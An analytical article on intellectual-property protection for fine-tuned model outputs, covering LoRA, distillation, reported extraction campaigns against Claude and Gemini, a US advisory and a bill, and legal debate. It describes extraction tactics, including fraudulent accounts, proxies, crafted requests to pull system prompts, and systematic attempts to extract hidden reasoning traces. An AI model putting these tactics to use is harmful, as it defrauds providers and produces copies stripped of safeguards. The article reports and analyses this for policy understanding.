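# Intellectual-Property Protection for the Outputs of Fine-Tuned Models Built on Third-Party Foundation Models

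## Fine-tuned models, base models and copying through outputs

Intellectual-property protection for the outputs of fine-tuned models concerns what a company can do when it builds an AI product on another company's model and a rival copies that product by collecting its answers. The underlying model, called a foundation model or base model, is a general-purpose system that the base developer has trained on an enormous body of data. Few companies can afford to train one, but many can afford to fine-tune an existing one (train it further on a smaller, usually private dataset) and sell access to the result. A company that does this is the downstream developer. Both developers may have rights in the same product, but their rights differ.

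A hypothetical firm fine-tunes another company's model for financial analysis and sells access to banks and investors. Its dataset is a few thousand questions about company accounts, each answered by one of its own analysts. A competitor signs up, submits thousands of questions, saves the answers and trains a competing product on them. Both the firm's work and the threat are realistic. Microsoft lists complex financial analysis among the tasks that fine-tuning can improve. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a February report on hostile uses of AI, describes such a target and warns companies that sell model access to watch for customers harvesting answers in this way.

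### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn a piece of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the weights. In supervised fine-tuning the data are pairs of a question x and a desired answer y, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer, given the question and the tokens before it:

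$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here Φ stands for the weights and y_t for the t-th token of the answer. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the new data only has to supply what the base model lacks. Google Cloud says a typical dataset for fine-tuning its Gemini models has hundreds to thousands of examples.

In full fine-tuning every weight can change, and the product is as big as the base model. That becomes expensive when a company wants many versions. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, worked with GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 175 billion weights, and each separately tuned copy of it took up 350 gigabytes. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the base weights frozen and trains a small correction to them. A weight matrix W with d rows and k columns becomes

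$$W' = W + BA$$

where B has d rows and only r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is far smaller than d or k. With d and k both at 12,288, W holds about 151 million numbers. At r = 4, B and A together hold about 98,000. B starts out as all zeros, so that at the first step the fine-tuned model is identical to the base model, and training moves it away from there.

Hu and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, which cut the file they had to store for each version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

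The AI company Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over a wide range of adapter sizes. Its *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA performs as well on small and medium datasets but falls behind once the data exceed what its small matrices can hold. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures even when they perform equally well, which could matter to anyone trying to identify a model by inspecting its weights.

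So the financial firm's contribution may be a file of some tens of megabytes that does nothing without the base model. The file is easy to separate from the base developer's work, but its effect on the answers is not, because every adapted layer adds the output of BA to the output of W and passes on the sum. No sentence of an answer can therefore be attributed to the firm's part alone or to the base developer's alone.

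### Where the weights end up

A downstream developer can fine-tune a model through a provider's service or work on downloaded weights. When it uses a service, the developer uploads its data, the provider runs the training, and the developer can query the resulting model but does not possess it. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* sets out typical terms for one such service: the fine-tuned model is for the customer's exclusive use, and the customer can delete it at any time but cannot download it. Similarly, on Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS stores the tuned model and gives the customer an identifier for calling it.

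The second arrangement is possible only where the base developer has published its weights, as Meta has for Llama and Alibaba for Qwen. The firm can then train on its own or rented machines. The deciding factor is who holds the weights afterwards, which may not be the party that ran the training. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a service in which Google does the training but writes the finished weights to the customer's own storage, and the customer may export them and run them elsewhere. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* describes how a firm can fine-tune open weights itself and then import them to Amazon to run, and notes that the firm must comply with the base model's licence.

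Each arrangement has drawbacks. A firm that never holds the weights cannot have them stolen from its own systems, but they can be stolen from its provider, and the firm depends on that provider to keep the service running. OpenAI, for example, is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. New organisations lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running only until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. A firm with downloaded weights avoids this dependence but must protect a file that anyone who copied it could run.

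### Distillation

The competitor's method, distillation, trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on the theory of distillation, traces the method to 2006, when Bucilua and colleagues used a large model to generate training data for a smaller one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean later named it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to put the abilities of a large, slow model into one cheap enough to serve to many users.

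Hinton and colleagues argue that a teacher is useful because of how it spreads its probabilities over the wrong answers as well as the right one. Given a picture of a BMW, a model assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" but a far larger one than to "carrot", and the difference carries information about which things look alike. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the normal way and 74 when also trained to match the large one's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training material. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. A student with access to a teacher's probabilities can therefore learn to handle kinds of input on which nobody queried the teacher.

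For language models this form of distillation compares two probability distributions at each position in the text: the teacher's, q, and the student's, p. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{v} q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when student and teacher agree exactly. Training minimises its total over all positions, often after flattening both distributions (raising the "temperature") so that the small probabilities count for more.

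A paying customer seldom has the teacher's full probabilities. The financial firm's competitor gets text, and so must use the second form: collect N questions x_i with the product's answers y_i, then minimise the negative log-likelihood of those answers under the student's weights θ,

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t} \log p_{\theta}(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the second loss is a special case of the first, in which the student sees only the token that the teacher produced. When q puts all its probability on that token, the KL sum reduces to −log p of the token. If the firm's model gave "risky" a probability of 60% and "stable" 35%, the competitor sees only one word and neither probability. It can recover some of this information by asking the same question many times, but it pays for each attempt.

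Training a model on another model's generated text alone works well enough to be the standard approach. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) described the method for machine translation, in which a teacher model translates a set of source sentences and a student model trains on those translations as if they were the correct ones. *SODA* (2026) still treats this method as the baseline for learning from models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose developers give outsiders only generated text.

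The competitor's loss is the fine-tuning formula with the sign reversed, so minimising the loss is the same as maximising the formula. The competitor is doing what the firm did, except that the firm trained on answers its analysts wrote and the competitor trains on answers the firm's model wrote. Nothing in the technique marks it as copying, which is a good part of why people disagree about it.

Much distillation is allowed. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, treats all distillation within one company, or from an open model under a permissive licence, as authorised. Developers use distillation to make models small enough for a phone, to cut running costs, and to specialise a model for a field such as the life sciences. Google Cloud sells it as a service, and customers choose a large open model, GLM 5.2,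 as the teacher and a small Qwen or Gemma model as the student. Google's threat analysts, however, call distillation from Gemini without permission a violation of Google's terms. The distinction is permission, and distillation without it has several names. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "adversarial distillation", while Google uses "model extraction" and "distillation attacks". A more neutral term for the collecting itself is output extraction, which means systematically querying a model without permission to gather answers for training a copy or a competitor.

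### What a rival can take

The financial firm's product contains four valuable things, and a rival obtains each in a different way. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers all four.

Stealing a model's weights gives an attacker the most complete copy, since whoever has them can run the product itself. This usually means breaking into a computer or bribing someone with access. Zhao and colleagues judge it impractical to recover all the weights from the outputs of a model with billions of them, although attackers can recover some components.

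The private training data, here the analysts' questions and answers, can leak through the model because language models memorise some of what they train on. Researchers have extracted verbatim training passages from GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. Rare or oddly formatted text is the most likely to leak, which raises the risk for a dataset full of account tables.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the firm places before every customer's question, such as how to cite a company filing or when to refuse a forecast. Attackers extract such prompts with crafted requests or infer them from patterns in the answers.

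That leaves behaviour, or how the product answers: which ratios it computes, what it flags in a balance sheet and how it hedges. Output extraction mainly copies this behaviour. Zhao and colleagues define the attack as building a dataset of questions paired with the target's answers, then choosing, among the models the attacker could train, the one whose answers differ least from the target's. The copy may have a different architecture, base model and weights, and the attacker can make it without taking any files from the firm's servers.

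The categories overlap slightly, since a large enough collection of answers will probably contain some memorised training text and some traces of the system prompt. The most informative outputs are reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Providers often hide or summarise them, and several reported campaigns have tried to extract them.

### Who holds and sees what

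Three other parties may come between the base developer and the person who reads an answer. The first is the host, the cloud platform that runs the model and relays questions and answers. The downstream developer comes next, sometimes followed by a reseller, which sells access to other companies' models with or without their permission.

| Party | What it holds | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | The base weights | Little or nothing of the traffic, if another company is the host |
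| Host | The running model, often including the fine-tuned weights | Questions, answers and system prompt, under the downstream developer's account |
| Downstream developer | The private data and system prompt; the weights too, if it fine-tuned a downloaded model | Its own customers' accounts, and whatever questions and answers it logs |
| Reseller | An account with the downstream developer or with another reseller | Its own customers and their traffic |
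| User | The answers it has received | Its own questions and answers |

A written policy can prevent the base developer from seeing customers' data. Microsoft does not share customers' prompts, outputs or training data with the developers of some of the models it hosts, including OpenAI's. Under separate terms for some other models in its catalogue, Microsoft may give the developer the customer's contact details and usage volume. In both cases, the customer is the financial firm, which holds the account.

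Microsoft does scan the traffic for patterns that suggest abuse, and automated or human reviewers may examine a sample. But it stores this data by the account holder's resource, so it can trace a suspicious run of questions only to the financial firm. Only the firm can tell which of its customers sent them, and if the rival bought access through a reseller, the firm sees only the reseller's account. When the base developer is also the host, as when a firm fine-tunes on OpenAI's own platform, one company fills the first two rows of the table. If the firm runs downloaded weights on its own machines, the firm is the host and the base developer sees nothing.

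### The legal rights

Any of these parties that wants to stop the copying needs a legal right, and four kinds come up repeatedly. Copyright gives the author of an original work control over copying and adapting it, and covers the work's expression but not its facts or ideas. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling a new invention for a limited term, in return for publishing how it works. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A contract is a set of promises that a court will enforce, usually only against someone who agreed to them.

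The last of these can apply where the others fail. Van Duijn and colleagues note that most commercial model providers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Breaking those terms can cause legal trouble whether or not copyright protects the outputs. In the financial case there may be two such agreements, one between the competitor and the firm, made when the competitor opened its account, and one between the firm and the base developer, which the competitor may never have seen.

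## The view that extracting outputs is theft

Some of the largest AI developers and the US government consider it worse than a breach of contract when a rival trains on a model's answers without permission. Google Threat Intelligence Group states this view most plainly, calling output extraction "a method of intellectual property theft". Its analysts compare it with older industrial espionage, in which spies had to break into a company's computers to steal its technology. When a company sells access to a model, spies can instead open an account and ask questions.

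On 12 February 2026, the day Google's report came out, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House Select Committee on China. According to a Bloomberg story in Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on what it and other American labs had built. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, prefers the term "illicit distillation". Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), defines this as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and reproduce them in another model without authorisation.

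The accusations tend to get stronger as other people repeat them. The press quoted the term "free-ride", but FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, describes DeepSeek's conduct as stealing. In April, Yusuf Mahmood, who has written for the America First Policy Institute, told the same House committee that Google was among the companies that had accused Chinese firms, and cited Google's February report. But Google's analysts blamed extraction on private companies and researchers around the world, and named none of them.

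### From costly behaviour to theft

On this view, a model's value lies in its answers. Customers pay for them, and the developer has spent heavily on computing, data and research to make them good. A rival that collects enough of them can train a model to behave similarly without doing the research. Google says this lets the rival develop its model faster and at much lower cost. In February Anthropic made the same point in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which describes competitors acquiring capabilities in "a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". A sponsor of an October bill on the subject said in an interview for Johnson (2026), *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

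Some of the accused labs paid for access. US agencies describe bulk purchases of premium subscriptions that teams of developers then shared. On the theft view, paying doesn't excuse the extraction, because the fee bought the right to use the answers, not to build a substitute for the model.

People who hold this view also point to concealment. Anthropic describes networks of accounts opened with false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys (the credentials software uses to call a model). A company that believed it was entitled to the answers would presumably buy them in its own name. They infer that the copier hides because it knows the developer would refuse permission.

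This step is weaker than it looks. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, so a Chinese firm that only wanted help with its own code would need the same false accounts. Hiding shows that the firm knew it was barred from using Claude, but not what it meant to use Claude for. Using a stolen card is theft from the cardholder, whatever the thief buys with it. A commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), makes this objection and argues that Anthropic uses a single phrase, "distillation attack", for breach of contract, account fraud and the covert forwarding of customers' data.

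The copiers' attempts to defeat protections aimed specifically at distillation are better evidence of their intent. Anthropic, for example, hides Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic says that one lab sent more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting the trace, and then built a larger campaign on the few techniques that worked. An ordinary customer would probably have no need to do that.

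Anthropic and OpenAI add that a copied model usually loses the safeguards of the original, such as refusals to help with biological weapons. That may be the more serious worry for a government, but it doesn't make the copying theft, because a copy made with permission could lose its safeguards just as easily.

### What the companies disclosed

In one campaign that Google described in detail, someone sent Gemini over 100,000 prompts, at least one of which told the model to keep its thinking in the same language as the user's question. Google's analysts inferred from the breadth of the questions that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. They say their systems caught the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces. They did not say who was behind it, how many accounts took part or how long it lasted.

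OpenAI told the committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that disguise where a request comes from. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI also said that Chinese model providers and university labs were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors. This wider claim rests on inference, because it describes what the outputs would be useful for without showing that anyone trained a model on them.

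Anthropic has published the most about output extraction. On 23 February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report covers seven labs.

| Lab | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
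| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total | none given |
| SenseTime | not named | no total | none given |

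The totals are a poor guide to intensity because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, while Moonshot's averages about 250,000 a day over the three months. No one outside Anthropic can tell how much of the rise since February comes from more copying and how much from better detection.

The totals are also only an upper limit on what each lab collected directly for training, within the traffic that Anthropic caught, because an exchange does not necessarily become a training example. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu in one ten-day period were used to clean up reasoning traces that Zhipu already had. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's almost 300,000 times in ten days, and kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

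According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained partly on Claude transcripts it had bought from data vendors. A buyer like that may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms for those exchanges. Only someone who sees extraction as theft, and not just as a broken contract, can compare the buyer to a receiver of stolen goods.

Anthropic explained its attributions more fully in February than in September. In February, it said it had matched IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic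 to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's claims are specific, but outsiders can check almost none of them. The February post contains one example prompt, which Anthropic says approximates the real ones. In the September report, Anthropic again claims "high confidence" in its attributions but doesn't explain the grounds for each lab. It lists web domains and a network address for a deceptive dating-app operation, but none for the seven labs. It also says that some of the accounts it had linked to Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the labs buy access from the same proxy services. Linking an account to a lab is therefore not enough to establish whose requests it carried.

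I still consider the disclosures good evidence that large-scale extraction of Claude is happening, but we have only Anthropic's word for the exact totals and each lab's share.

### What the US government alleges

The White House took up the companies' case on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. He blamed mostly China-based actors for "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes him as writing that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and were "exploiting American expertise and innovation". He was making the same free-riding argument, but against a country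 rather than a company.

Johnson (2026) reported on 22 July, in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, that a White House official had made a more specific charge. The official said that Moonshot had covertly distilled Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available line of models, to build its new Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report does not support this. The Moonshot requests it describes went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different line of Claude models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The charge may still be true, since the government could have evidence that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish.

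On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They repeat the charge about Fable and Kimi K3. They also dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million, saying that it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

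The advisory's lists of models are detailed enough to check, and DeepSeek's is inconsistent with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which came out in August. It also includes Grok 4, which came out in July and could arguably fall within mid-2025. R1 was released in January 2025, when at least eight of the twelve models did not yet exist. The list also names a "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI has not released a model by that name, though it did release GPT-4.1 nano.

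DeepSeek kept updating both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions and given the wrong end date. But the claim as printed is impossible for several of the models, so the list is not reliable evidence of what DeepSeek used and when.

Moonshot's list has a different problem: it includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download it, run it and build on it commercially. Moonshot could have used it on its own machines without an account, and the Frontier Model Forum counts distillation from an openly licensed model as authorised. The agencies apparently listed models that Moonshot had used and did not separate out those that required permission. This is a serious mistake in an advisory about the extraction of "restricted proprietary functionalities".

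In their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies don't explain how they traced the requests to either firm. The advisory also may not be fully independent of Anthropic's reports, since Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities. The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, not a supplement to it. The volume of requests alone cannot establish that, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

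The accused companies have said little in the coverage of these disclosures. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately answered requests for comment on OpenAI's memo. DeepSeek had denied part of the charge in 2025, when its researchers told the referees of their *Nature* paper on R1 that the model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had been exposed to AI-written text on the open web. China's commerce ministry rejected the American government's accusations as having no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

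### The bill and the threat of sanctions

A bill in Congress uses the word "theft" in its title. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later, by 43 votes to 0 according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

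The text as introduced defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also involve getting around access controls, using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid training on outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from signs such as query volume, coordination between accounts and timing that matches the development of a rival model. Anthropic used much the same signs against MiniMax.

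Within 210 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to report which foreign entities had carried out such attacks. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill would also create a public list of attackers and authorise sanctions. Legisletter's *H.R. 8283* explains that the Commerce Department could put offenders on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, and that the President could freeze their property in the United States. These measures would penalise a Chinese lab that relies on American chips or customers more heavily than most contract claims would.

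Critics object to how little the government would need to show. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports concerns that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions, because they are private contracts that vary and change, and that the public list could rest on AI companies' own disclosures. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list. Given the errors in the September advisory, I think the request for published evidence is hard to refuse.

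何 also reports that NSTM-4 treats existing computer-fraud and trade-secret law as inadequate against large-scale extraction. So the government calls extraction theft but apparently doubts that current law can deal with it. Whether current law can do so is a question for property law.

### Whether the argument reaches a small developer

All the campaigns above targeted frontier models that their developers had built from scratch. The financial firm is in a different position because it fine-tuned another company's model.

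The premise about cost also holds at a smaller scale. Suppose the firm's analysts wrote 5,000 answers and spent twenty minutes on each. That is nearly 1,700 hours, or about a year of one person's work. A competitor could collect 5,000 answers from the product for the price of the queries. The analysts' work costs a tiny fraction of what a frontier model does, but it may be most of what the firm has invested.

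The premise about value is harder to carry over, because the product's fluency and general reasoning came from the base developer. What the competitor gains from the answers depends on the model it starts from. The firm's complaint is strongest if the competitor has licensed the same base model, because the competitor then already has those general abilities and takes chiefly the firm's contribution. If the competitor starts from a much weaker model, the same answers also teach it things that the base developer paid for. The firm is then complaining partly about the loss of something that was never its own, and the base developer has a grievance even though nobody queried its model directly.

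Extraction may involve no concealment. A competitor in the same country can open an account in its own name, pay with its own card and send a few thousand questions. This is neither covert nor industrial in scale, so Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation doesn't cover it. Google's definition does, because it requires only that someone with legitimate access systematically collected outputs to train another model. A small developer that wants to call this theft therefore has to rely on Google's broader argument and defend the claim that open, paid-for questioning can be stealing.

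H.R. 8283 would help such a firm only in some cases. Its definition of an owner includes any American company whose intellectual-property or contractual rights, including rights under a licence, let it control access to a "version, instance, or deployment" of a closed-source model. A downstream developer could plausibly qualify as the owner of its own fine-tuned version. But the bill's sanctions apply only to foreign entities, so it offers no remedy against an American competitor, even if the copying fits the bill's definition of an attack.

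## The views that it is improper access, or fair competition

Some critics of the extraction campaigns think the accused labs did wrong by lying to gain access, but don't call the campaigns theft. Other people don't object at all. They think that training on a rival's answers is ordinary competition, and that the companies complaining about it have done much the same to everyone else.

### The wrong is in the access

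In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a July commentary first published by the legal site Lawfare, Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026) argues for the first position. A distiller never enters the developer's systems or downloads its weights, and sees only the answers to its prompts. If it stole anything, it must be intellectual property conveyed in those answers, and he finds none that fits. Copyright can cover the model's software, but the answers don't contain the software. Training on answers doesn't by itself carry out a patented method, and the frontier labs haven't alleged that it does. Trade secrets come closest, because developers keep much about their models secret, but anyone with an account can get ordinary answers.

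Sokhansanj thinks Congress would do more harm than good if it filled this gap by giving developers a property right in outputs. US copyright law protects AI-generated text only where a human contributed enough of the authorship, so the new right would let a lab control text that nobody at the lab wrote. A bank that put a model's summaries into its own reports might then need the developer's permission to publish them. He adds that the labs built their models on published research, open-source software and human writing in general, and that letting them stop others from learning from their work in the same way would concentrate power in a few companies.

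The remaining objection is to the conduct, such as using false identities, misrepresented credentials, and proxies that let a customer return after the developer has cut it off. Sokhansanj thinks these could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, whereas an ordinary breach of a provider's terms generally does not. A commentary on the national-security site War on the Rocks similarly distinguishes breaking a user agreement, which is usually a civil matter, from a fraudulent scheme to gain access. But it also describes the fraud as a way of stealing trade secrets, so the view that this is improper access can overlap with the view that it is theft.

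Two of Sokhansanj's factual premises have weakened since July. He concedes that the trade-secret argument would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning traces or token probabilities, but says there is no evidence that they can. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI listed extracting reasoning as one of the campaigns' tactics, and Anthropic described one lab's systematic attempts to do it. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic published the extracted traces, so outsiders can't tell how complete they were.

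He also doubts that distillation matters much to the strongest Chinese labs, because Anthropic's February report attributed so few exchanges to DeepSeek. The September report attributed about eighty times as many to DeepSeek. Those exchanges took place in July 2026, so they can't explain DeepSeek's earlier models, but DeepSeek is no longer a good example of a lab that hardly distils Claude.

Second-hand copies are a harder problem for this view. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a guide for software developers, also treats how a company acquired the outputs as decisive. It says the hardest outputs to reach with any legal claim are those already circulating on the open internet, because a lab that trains on them may have deceived nobody. Anthropic says SenseTime bought Claude transcripts from data vendors. If a vendor lied to get them, the vendor committed the fraud,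 and SenseTime's responsibility depends on what it knew.

Sokhansanj's proposals therefore focus on access. He wants labs to detect customers who evade their controls, and to tell each other and the government what they learn about fake accounts and proxy networks. Competitors that agree on whom to refuse can face antitrust liability, so he suggests a targeted safe harbour. The government could also gather this information itself and help labs build computer-fraud cases. He accepts that sanctions like those in H.R. 8283 may have a place, but expects them to work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation.

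He opposes defining distillation as trade-secret theft under the Economic Espionage Act, a criminal law, because the definition would eventually spread to private lawsuits. He would accept tougher measures if the risk proves serious, but he first wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities or removes safeguards, and whether open models already offer the same help.

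### Learning from a rival's product

People who defend distillation as fair competition say that querying a model is a form of reverse engineering, like buying a rival's car, taking it apart and using what you learn. Trade-secret law in both the United States and the European Union treats reverse engineering as a legitimate way to discover a secret. In Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*, Ridoan Karim argues that the distiller observes a product's behaviour from outside and infers how it works, without seeing its source code or weights.

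Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, applies the comparison to European law and sees no obvious reason to treat prompts to a publicly offered AI service differently. She also doubts that outputs can be called confidential when thousands of users can obtain them. She worries more about the purpose of the restrictions. Anthropic stopped developers from using its cheaper Claude subscriptions with outside coding tools, which she thinks pushes them towards Anthropic's own tool or its separate pricing for software access. She wants competition authorities to examine such terms when a company with market power uses them this way.

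The obvious reply is that the carmaker bought the car outright and owes the seller nothing more, whereas a customer of Claude, or of the financial firm's product, owns no copy of the model. The customer sends questions to a model that someone else controls, under terms it has accepted. Legal Layer calls this arrangement "possession with strings" and argues that a distiller who knowingly breaks a term against distillation loses the legal protection for reverse engineering.

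Legal Layer also sets out the best objection to its own argument, which is that Congress deliberately chose not to treat reverse engineering as improper under trade-secret law, and a company shouldn't be able to undo that choice in its terms of service. The seller would then have only a contract claim. No court has settled the point for distillation. RIIPL, an institute at Rutgers University, raised the same issue about a lawsuit by OpenEvidence, which sells a medical AI product, when it asked whether judges would see strategic prompting as buying a product and taking it apart. The OpenEvidence case is closer to the financial firm's than any dispute between frontier labs is.

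Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* also argues that a teardown examines a finished good, whereas distillation targets the learned abilities that produce a model's answers. This distinction is less convincing, since engineers who dismantle an engine also want to know what makes it perform well. The ownership point is stronger because it doesn't depend on how anyone describes the thing being copied.

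### Musk's testimony

The best-known evidence that AI companies distil one another's models came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped to found, over what he calls the betrayal of its non-profit mission. On 30 April 2026, while Musk was under oath in court, an OpenAI lawyer asked him whether xAI, his own AI company, had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk first tried to avoid the question, according to Bernama (2026). TechRound, citing the New York Times, reports that he answered "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies" and admitted that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called the practice common but "less and less accepted".

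His admission about xAI is good evidence because it was against his company's interest. His claim about the rest of the industry is weaker, because he had an obvious reason to make xAI's conduct sound ordinary and, in the reported answer, he named no other company. He also told the court that it was standard practice to use other AIs "to validate your AI". That could mean only testing a finished model against GPT, which copies nothing, or using GPT's evaluations as a training signal, which transfers some of GPT's judgement to the new model and which Sokhansanj counts as distillation.

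A practice can break companies' own rules even if all of them engage in it. Legal Layer lists SpaceXAI, the current name of Musk's AI business, among the providers that forbid customers to use their outputs to build competing models.

### The charge of inconsistency

American AI companies trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. When publishers sued, most of the companies relied on fair use, the rule in US copyright law that some unauthorised copying is not infringement. *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* (Wright, 2026) sets the publishers' complaint beside the labs' complaint about distillers. Anupam Chander of Georgetown's law school said in an NPR report, *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft* (Ruwitch, 2026), that the companies themselves defend learning from copyrighted work as "a perfectly fair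 use" of it.

Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses the US government of inconsistency, writing that it "can't have it both ways". On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department intervened in the copyright litigation between OpenAI and publishers including the New York Times, and defended training on copyrighted text. About a week later, three other federal agencies published their advisory against Chinese distillation.

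The Department of Justice argues in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) that training is fair because a developer copies articles to learn patterns in language, not to republish what the articles express. It compares this to how the novelist Joan Didion, as a teenager, typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. Her books later competed with other authors' books, but she didn't owe Hemingway payment for each one. The department says lost sales count as copyright harm only when the competing text is substantially similar to the original. It also quotes the Supreme Court's view that copyright's primary objective is not "to reward the labor of authors".

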